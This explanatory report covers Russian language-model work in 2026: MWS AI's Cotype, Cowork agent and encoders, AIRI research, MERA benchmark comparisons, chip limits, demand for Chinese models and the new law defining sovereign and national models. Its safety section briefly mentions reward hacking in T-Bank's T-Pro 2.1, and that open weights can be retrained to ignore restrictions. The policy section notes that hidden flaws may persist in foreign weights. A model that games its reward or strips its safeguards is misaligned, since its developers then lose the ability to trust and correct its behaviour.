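MTS trains the Cotype family on its own data but uses the weights of foreign open models, according to Компьютерра's *МТС создала с нуля ИИ-модель для поиска по документам и классификации текстов* (2026). The article does not name those models. The sizes of the third-generation Cotype models do not reveal which ones MTS used, because both Qwen and Google, in its Gemma 2 family, have published models with 9 and 27 billion parameters.

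In October 2026 the company released MWS AI Cowork, an office agent that also runs inside the customer's network. An administrator connects it once to the customer's email, calendars and document stores. It then acts on behalf of each employee and can open only what that employee is allowed to open. Staff can save instructions for routine jobs, such as the data sources, checks and format for a monthly report, and then just ask for each month's report.

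CNews' *MWS AI выпустила универсального ИИ-агента для решения офисных задач в периметре компании* (2026) reported that customers can run Cowork with models from Sber or Yandex, or with open foreign ones, instead of Cotype. This lets MWS AI sell the agent to companies that prefer another developer's model. MWS AI predicts that Cowork will handle up to 90% of repetitive office work with information, but this is a sales forecast, not a measurement.

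### An encoder trained from scratch

In November 2026 MWS AI published two encoders, one of which it had trained from scratch. An encoder turns a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning, instead of writing an answer. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Компьютерра gives the example of a customer who complains that a company took payment twice for one order. The right instruction in the company's files is titled "refund for a repeated charge". A search for matching words could miss it, but the complaint and the instruction should have similar embeddings.

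Search programs often measure closeness by cosine similarity. They multiply the two lists number by number, add up the products and divide by the lengths of both lists. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the complaint has the embedding (0.8, 0.6), the refund instruction (0.6, 0.8) and a page about delivery times (0.8, −0.6). Each has length 1, so the division changes nothing:

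- complaint and refund instruction: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96
- complaint and delivery page: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.28

The program picks the refund instruction and passes it to a large language model, which writes the reply. This combination of search and writing is called retrieval-augmented generation. The company computes the embeddings of its documents once and stores them, so each new question requires only one new embedding. An encoder can also sort whole texts by topic or pick out names and telephone numbers.

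Developers usually train an encoder to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides. A generative model predicts each token only from the preceding ones, because the later ones do not exist yet when it generates text. Encoders cost less to train mainly because they are smaller. They can be useful with very few parameters because they do not have to compose fluent answers or store the facts to put in them.

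The encoder that MWS AI trained from scratch has 34 million parameters, about a ninetieth as many as Yandex's Alice AI Foundation uses for each token. If it learned from 3 trillion tokens, a generous amount for a model this small, training would take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, at six per parameter per token. That is less than 1/500 of the operations needed to train Yandex's model. Eight A100 cards running at 40% of their maximum speed could finish in about a week.

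The second encoder is larger, with 149 million parameters. MWS AI built it by continuing to train mmBERT, a model from Johns Hopkins University in the United States, on Russian and English text. *mmBERT* (2025) describes pretraining on 3 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages.

Both encoders are free for commercial use, and customers can train them further on their own data. Anton Kabaev, a technical lead at MWS AI, suggests that companies with many requests start with the smaller one, then test the larger one on the same data to see whether the improvement justifies the extra computation. The company reports that its encoders score higher on average than open encoders of similar size on 17 tasks from two public Russian test sets. Компьютерра does not give the scores or name the other encoders.

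### AIRI

AIRI is a non-profit organisation that mainly produces research papers. The second and third digits of its registration number, as listed by OpenSanctions, give the year it was set up, 2020. OpenSanctions also cites the US Treasury's sanctions search as a source for its entry on AIRI, so the institute is probably under American sanctions.

AIRI has 266 employees in 36 research groups. In 2024 its researchers published 91 papers at conferences ranked A or A*, the top two grades in a widely used ranking of computer science conferences. The chief executive is the mathematician Ivan Oseledets. The MGIMO AI Centre lists him as the winner of a 2026 Russian award for personal contribution to AI.

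Much of AIRI's work has little to do with chatbots. The publications featured on its site include a simulation of how crude oil and salt water wet quartz in an underground reservoir. In 2024 AIRI's most popular published code was GENA-LM, a model trained on human DNA. Like a text encoder, it learns by guessing hidden pieces of a sequence, and biologists can train it further to recognise particular kinds of DNA. The next most popular was nablaDFT, a dataset for predicting the energy of molecules.

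AIRI has also built a more general model, OmniFusion (2024), which answers questions about images. Its researchers connected existing image encoders to an existing language model by training adapters, small networks that convert the encoders' output into a form the language model can process. The open version uses the French model Mistral-7B.

### How much of a long text can a model use?

Some of AIRI's research concerns memory. Developers advertise how many tokens a model accepts, as MTS AI did with Cotype Pro 2, but a model may accept a long text and still miss important information in it. *BABILong* (2024), by Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues from AIRI and other institutions, measured how much of the text models use.

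The researchers started from bAbI, an older set of 20 kinds of simple reasoning problem. In one kind, a story might state that John picked up an apple and later that John went to the kitchen, and the model has to work out where the apple is. They scattered such sentences through the text of unrelated books. The question stays the same while the amount of filler grows, so a falling score shows that the added length makes the task harder for the model.

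Popular models effectively used only 10 to 20% of the text they could accept, which would be roughly 13,000 to 26,000 tokens for a model that accepts 128,000. They did worse when a question required several facts. The models tested, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and versions of Llama and Mistral, are now old, so the percentages no longer describe the best systems. The method is still useful because researchers can make the texts as long as they like.

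Retrieval-augmented generation, the approach behind MWS AI's document search, correctly answered about 60% of questions that need a single fact, regardless of the text's length. It has more trouble with questions that need several linked facts. For example, a search for "apple" finds the sentence in which John picks it up but can miss the one about the kitchen, which doesn't mention an apple.

The researchers got the longest range from recurrent memory transformers, which handled up to 50 million tokens after training on the test's tasks. These models process a text in segments and carry a small set of memory vectors from each segment to the next, so the computation grows in proportion to the text's length. A standard transformer compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the text roughly quadruples that part of the computation. The general models had not been trained on the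 test's tasks, so the result shows that the memory mechanism works, but not that a small model handles long texts better than GPT-4.

AriGraph, a 2024 project by an overlapping group, gave an agent a different kind of memory, a graph of short statements. As the agent explores a text-based game, a language model turns each observation into statements such as "the key is in the drawer" and links them in the graph. When something changes, the agent replaces the outdated statement. Before acting, it looks up the statements relevant to its goal, along with the past observations they came from. The agent ran on GPT-4 and outperformed agents with simpler memory, such as a full history or running summaries.

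### Looking for reasoning inside a model

AIRI also works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Models that write out their reasoning often use words such as "wait", "maybe" or "alternatively". In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (2025), Galichin, Dontsov, Oseledets and colleagues studied whether particular internal features accompany these words, and whether strengthening those features improves the answers.

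They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activity of a language model. At each token, a layer of the language model produces a vector *x* of several thousand numbers, and each number usually takes part in representing many different things. The autoencoder rewrites *x* as a sum of directions from a much larger set:

*x* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₙ*d*ₙ

Each direction *d* is a feature and each *f* is its strength. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but penalises using many features at once, so nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers can then try to work out what a feature represents from the texts in which it is active.

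There are tens of thousands of features, too many to inspect individually, so the team devised a measure called ReasonScore to find the ones most active around the reasoning words. Some of these features appeared in passages where the model expressed uncertainty, explored alternatives or checked its work. The team then tested them by steering, which means adding more of a feature's direction to *x* while the model writes.

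Strengthening the features raised scores on difficult reasoning tests by 2.2% and made the written reasoning 20.5% longer. The steering clearly changed the model's behaviour, which a correlation alone could not show. But models often do better when they write more before answering, so the gain may come from the extra length. ReasonScore also selects features by their link to certain words, so some of them may represent a hesitant writing style. Comparing these results with steering that lengthens the text equally by other means would help separate these explanations.

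The experiments used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an American model from Meta that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained further on reasoning examples from its own larger model, R1. This kind of interpretability work requires access to the model's weights, because researchers have to read and change the numbers inside the model. AriGraph could use GPT-4 because the agent needed only its text output.

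## What the developers share: tests, chips, Chinese models and state rules

### Scores on common tests

Few tests cover models from more than one of these developers. MERA comes closest to being a shared test. The table lists Russian models alongside some foreign ones, and a perfect score is 1.

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters (billions) | MERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | May 2024 | not stated | 0.642 |
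| T-Pro 1.0 | T-Bank | December 2024 | 32 | 0.629 |
| Cotype (preview) | MTS AI | December 2024 | not stated | 0.633 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 | 0.677 |
| GigaChat 2 Max | Sber | March 2025 | not stated | 0.670 |
| T-Pro 2.0 | T-Bank | July 2025 | 32 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | Alibaba | July 2025 | 235 | 0.795 |

At the end of 2024 MTS AI and T-Bank were nearly level, with overall scores 0.004 apart. The overall score is the average of 15 tasks, so a difference of six points on a single task would explain that gap. Developers also have some influence over their own results. MERA's *Cotype (preview)* (2024) records that MTS AI both submitted the model and wrote the instructions the model received before each task, including how to lay out program code.

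Two of Cotype's results suggest that public questions can inflate a score. MERA includes two exams on the same 57 academic subjects. On ruMMLU, whose answers are public, Cotype scored 90.3% and ranked fifth among all models. On MaMuRAMu, whose answers MERA keeps secret, it scored 82.7% and ranked 62nd. The gap could arise if ruMMLU questions were in the training data, perhaps by accident. MTS AI left the description of its training data blank, so outsiders cannot check. Only MaMuRAMu counts towards the overall score, so an inflated ruMMLU result would not raise it.

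Yandex is missing from the table. *T-pro 2.0* leaves YandexGPT 5 Pro out of its MERA comparison because of licensing restrictions, but includes it in other Russian tests. Some of those results follow, in per cent, with T-Pro 2.0 in reasoning mode.

| Test | YandexGPT 5 Pro | GigaChat 2 Max | T-Pro 2.0 | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Hard Ru (dialogue) | 19.1 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 85.1 | 95.7 |
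| WildChat Hard Ru (dialogue) | 12.1 | 10.1 | 72.6 | 41.4 | 90.3 |
| ruMMLU-Pro (academic) | 60.4 | 64.9 | 69.7 | 71.4 | – |
| ruGPQA Diamond (science) | 35.4 | 47.5 | 59.1 | 51.0 | 76.3 |
| ruMATH-500 (mathematics) | 68.2 | 70.2 | 94.0 | 76.6 | 97.2 |
| T-Math (olympiads) | 13.0 | 14.2 | 54.1 | 10.6 | 61.9 |
| ruLCB (programming) | 26.5 | 27.2 | 56.3 | 13.1 | 69.0 |

The dialogue scores are hard to reconcile with Yandex's own figures. Yandex reported that YandexGPT 5 Pro beat GPT-4o in 54% of comparisons, but on Arena Hard Ru it scored 19.1 to GPT-4o's 85.1. Both companies may have reported honestly, since their tests differed. T-Bank used deliberately difficult prompts and a DeepSeek model as the judge, and such judges tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Yandex chose its own tasks. Results on the tests with fixed answers fall somewhere in between. YandexGPT beat GPT-4o on olympiad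 problems and programming but lost by 8 to 16 points on the other three.

The comparison behind T-Pro's large lead in mathematics over the other Russian models is also uneven. T-Pro wrote out long reasoning before answering. GPT-4o does not do this, and the low scores of YandexGPT and GigaChat suggest that they didn't either. DeepSeek-R1 does reason first, and it beat T-Pro on all six tests for which the table gives scores for both. R1 came out six months before T-Pro but has about twenty times as many parameters.

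In these tests, T-Bank compared its own models with competitors' models but did not include a Cotype model. There is even less evidence for comparing the newest models. T-Pro 2.0 scored 96.6 on MATH-500 and 55.6 on LiveCodeBench, while Yandex's Alice AI Foundation scored 91.1 and 50.5. However, Alice AI Foundation is a base model with no post-training, so the scores do not show which developer is ahead. MWS AI has mostly published results on its own tasks.

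The organisation behind MERA decides which abilities the leaderboard measures, but it is not independent of the developers that compete there. AI Alliance (2026) lists Yandex and T-Technologies as members, and the chairman of its supervisory board, Alexander Vedyakhin, is a senior executive at Sber. This does not mean that anyone has tampered with the results, and secret answers make tampering harder.

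MERA scores give a rough measure of how far Russian models trail Chinese ones. Alibaba's reasoning model scores 0.135 higher than T-Pro 2.0, but part of that gap arose because MERA did not support reasoning mode when T-Bank ran its tests. In a more recent comparison by Yandex, an early version of its Alice AI Foundation trailed the Chinese model GLM-5 by more than 30 points on agent tasks.

### Chips and money

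All the hardware the developers name is American. Yandex trained YaLM-100B on Nvidia A100 cards, T-Bank used the newer H100, and MTS AI ran its MERA test on four A100s. Since August 2022 the United States has required a licence to export either card to Russia. T-Bank used the H100 even though it went on sale only after that, so the controls have not entirely stopped Russian developers from buying or renting these cards. The controls probably make the cards scarcer and more expensive.

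A rough calculation shows what scarcity would mean. An A100 can perform at most about 3.1 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, and a well-run training job achieves perhaps 40% of that. The 800 cards that trained YaLM-100B would then need:

- about 38 days for Alice AI Foundation (3.3 × 10²³ operations)
- about 275 days for a from-scratch replacement for Yandex's flagship, with 22 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens (2.4 × 10²⁴ operations)

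Mixture-of-experts models usually run less efficiently on the cards, so the real times could be twice as long. Even so, Yandex could have trained its September model on the kind of cards it already had in 2022. A new flagship would need several times as many cards or much newer ones. T-Bank's fine-tuning and preference training for T-Pro 2.0, at about 1,200 card-hours, would take a few hours at most on the same 800 cards.

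Russian customers do not yet spend enough on language models to pay for many such projects. MWS Cloud, the cloud business of MTS Web Services, expects the Russian market for language models sold from the cloud to reach almost 1.5 billion roubles in 2026. At 80 roubles to the dollar, that is about 19 million dollars for all suppliers. If an A100 cost one dollar an hour, the flagship's 5.3 million card-hours would cost more than a quarter of that, before staff, data or failed experiments. The forecast excludes models that customers run on their own servers, which is how MWS AI sells Cotype. Yandex can also draw on its advertising income, and a bank can justify a model by what it saves, but a company that only sold access to its models would struggle to pay for pretraining.

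### Demand for Chinese models

Along with its forecast, MWS Cloud reported that Russian companies used 39.1 billion tokens on Chinese models in all of 2025 and 11.3 times as many in the first half of 2026 (CNews, *Потребление китайских LLM в России выросло более чем в 11 раз*, 2026). Because the second period is half as long, average monthly use rose more than twentyfold. Qwen, GLM and Kimi were the most popular families. The customers are mainly large companies, which use the models most often for support chatbots and marketing texts.

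MWS Cloud counted only traffic on two of its own platforms, MWS GPT and MWS GPT Model Hub, and it sells access to these models. Rapid growth is common on a new platform, and software agents use far more tokens than chatbots. The figure is also not evidence that customers abandoned Russian models, whose use may have grown too.

The absolute numbers are also small. In 2026 MWS Cloud's platforms processed about 74 billion tokens a month on Chinese models. T-Pro 2.1 handles 116 million requests a month inside T-Bank alone, so it may process more tokens than that, and would if a request and its answer averaged over 640 tokens. But T-Pro 2.1 is a retrained Qwen model, so it adds to Russia's use of Chinese weights.

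T-Bank has kept its own models but also connects its services to other companies' assistants. In November 2026 its investment arm added a plug-in to the catalogue of Yandex's Alice AI. Customers can ask Alice how their portfolio has changed over the past month and which assets affected it most. CNews' *«Т-Банк Инвестиции» добавили «Алису AI» для анализа инвестиционного портфеля* (2026) reported that the plug-in can only read information at first, with trading to follow. Customers had been able to link their accounts to ChatGPT, Claude and Russian assistants since August, and T-Bank says Alice is technically simpler to connect.

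Any slowdown in Chinese releases would affect Russian developers, and one could happen if American export controls left Chinese laboratories short of chips. The effects described here are inferred. Existing models would keep working, but progress would slow most where Russian developers' own adaptation adds least. T-Pro 2.0, T-Bank's adaptation of Qwen3-32B, came out about three months after Qwen3 but hardly improved on its reasoning, so the bank's next large gain in reasoning probably depends on Alibaba's next model. MWS AI would face the same problem with Cotype, although its office agent also runs on models from Sber and Yandex. Yandex would be affected least, and the models it trains from scratch would compare better if their Chinese rivals improved more slowly. Developers could also start from American open models such as Nvidia's Nemotron, but the United States already restricts exports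 to Russia.

### What the law counts as a Russian model

In 2026 Russia passed its first law on large AI models, Federal Law 243-FZ. The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, approved it on 8 July, and the official text appeared on 26 July after the president signed it, as Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reported. The law covers general-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters. MWS AI's two encoders and the smallest T-Decision-1 model are below that minimum.

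The law creates two privileged categories, sovereign and national, whose developers can receive state support. The developer must be a company under the control of the Russian state or of Russian citizens who hold no other citizenship. It must keep its data in Russia, in data centres that Russian companies own, and the model must comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". The categories differ in what the developer may borrow:

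- **Sovereign model.** The developer must be able to repeat the whole development cycle, including training, with its own resources. The law firm Firm.One sets out this condition in *Закон о поддержке развития технологий ИИ* (2026).
- **National model.** The developer may use foreign components if they have an open licence.

A model that starts from Qwen's weights cannot be sovereign, because its Russian developer cannot repeat Alibaba's pretraining. This rules out Alice AI LLM and T-Pro, as well as Cotype, which MTS builds on foreign open models. All three could still qualify as national. On 27 November the Ministry of Digital Development opened draft by-laws for public comment, and CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026) confirms that national models may build on foreign open ones if Russian companies create them and train them in Russia.

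How much the Russian company must add is less clear. In August the trade publication Sostav reported in *Правительство определило требования к национальным ИИ-моделям* (2026) that only developers with full control over a model's key components would qualify. T-Bank has that control if it means the right and the ability to change the weights, but not if it means being able to recreate them. Under the second definition, the permission to use foreign models would be of little use.

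Yandex's position has changed since the government presented the bill. In June, unnamed sources said that Sber's model fitted the sovereign category and Yandex's the national one, according to SecurityLab's *Под суверенную модель подходит «Сбер», под национальную — «Яндекс»* (2026). Yandex then released Alice AI Foundation. It trained this model from scratch and could presumably do so again, so the model may qualify as sovereign despite the Chinese research in its design. It would not qualify under the stricter reading of the Duma deputy Anton Tkachev, who told the television channel Zvezda that everything in a sovereign model must be Russian, starting with the hardware. Few large models could meet that condition while developers train on Nvidia cards, and Firm.One's summary of the law does not include it.

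People use "sovereign" more loosely outside legal contexts. At an exhibition in July, Vedyakhin said that the AI Alliance's members form the foundation of Russia's sovereign AI. He gave T-Pro 2.1 and Alice AI LLM as examples of the members' own models, though both began as Qwen models.

### Who should have to use Russian models?

The categories will matter most if the government makes using these models compulsory. From 1 March 2027 it can name cases in which organisations may use only sovereign or national models. In SecurityLab's *Российский ИИ по обязанности* (2026), the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, lists four areas for stricter rules: education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure. He expects developers to register at least two sovereign models and several national ones in spring 2027.

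Russian law counts parts of banking as critical infrastructure, so the rules could apply to T-Bank's own systems, though the bank would have time to adapt. Thotahewage and Tarasenko (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* that the requirement will not apply until September 2032 to systems that use models already created or in operation on 1 March 2027, as long as the data stays in Russia.

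Some participants in a government strategy session wanted to allow only sovereign models (in practice, models trained from scratch) in these areas. Others wanted organisations to be free to install open models and train them further. The ministry would accept both sovereign and national models, with some exceptions, and would let an organisation that uses a sovereign model also run a foreign open one.

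The economic argument for a strict rule is that Russian developers need customers and income to improve. Shadaev makes this argument in reply to large companies, which point out that open models are free and sometimes better than Russian ones. The small cloud market supports his argument, since few companies could recover the cost of pretraining from sales. The other argument is about security. A company can read and rewrite open-source software, but an open-weight model comes without its training data and its weights can't be read like code. A Russian developer therefore cannot fully check what Alibaba's model learned. Further training changes some of the model's behaviour but may leave hidden flaws in place.

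However, a strict rule would make hospitals and ministries pay more for a narrower choice of models. In spring 2026, an earlier government draft proposed a category of "trusted" models, which federal security bodies would verify, according to Digital Watch's *Russia advances draft AI regulation framework*. The draft also required sovereign and national models to be trained only on Russian data and created only by Russian citizens. Rosneft, MegaFon, Wildberries and others warned that these requirements would raise the cost of introducing AI by 20 to 40% and double the time needed to bring products to market. The government dropped the requirements and the "trusted" category. The estimate came from companies that opposed the rules, and it concerned restrictions on data and staff, so it is weak evidence of what requiring training from scratch would cost.

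The lack of competition is a stronger objection. If only two developers have sovereign models, public bodies will have little power over price or quality. Firm.One warns that the antitrust authority could treat developers with protected markets as dominant companies and take action against them. T-Bank's success with T-Pro 2.1 also weakens the case for a strict rule, because the rule would exclude a cheap method that works.

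The security argument is most convincing for systems where a hidden flaw could do serious damage, such as the control of a power grid. For a school's teaching assistant, the quality of the answers matters more. The ministry has proposed running Russian and foreign models side by side. Shadaev wants organisations to give both the same tasks and see where the open models do better, which would be more informative than most of the tests that the developers now publish.

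### Safety

T-Bank's researchers write that they filtered T-Pro 2.0's post-training data for toxicity and safety and that they provide guidelines for responsible use. They do not support using the model for disinformation, targeting individuals or restricting access to information. Their main evaluation covers knowledge, dialogue and reasoning, so it does not show how well the filtering worked. The public demo relied on what the models had learned and added no filter on the server. As with any open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and train the model to ignore its restrictions. Safety researchers will probably learn more from the bank's account of reward hacking in T-Pro 2.1.

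The MERA page for Cotype, MTS AI's model, includes ethics results. In one test, the model had to choose the better of two answers, so guessing would score 50%. It scored 89.7% on harmlessness, 85.2% on honesty and 79.7% on helpfulness. It recognised hate speech correctly in 83.8% of cases overall, but in only 68.6% when the target was men, compared with 87.0% for women. Some target groups seem to have very few test cases, since the 85.7% score for migrants matches six correct answers out of seven.

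In the ruEthics test, a model has to classify whether an action is right, good or ethical. MERA measures how closely its answers correlate with human labels for criteria such as law and justice. Cotype's correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.50, on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means none. It ranked 57th for hate speech, 70th for choosing between answers and 72nd for ethics, all below its overall rank of 43rd.

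None of these tasks counts towards MERA's overall score, so a developer can climb the leaderboard without improving on them. They also measure recognition, and a model that reliably identifies hate speech may still write it when a user asks. Checking for that would require a separate refusal test.

Yandex's September release is a base model, so it has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who builds a product on it has to add that training.

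The new law will require developers of sovereign and national models to take safety measures, set rules for operating the models and keep technical documentation of their main parameters and limitations. Firm.One does not mention any duty to publish this documentation. The mandatory check against spiritual and moral values applies to a model's output, and the government has not yet decided how the check will work.
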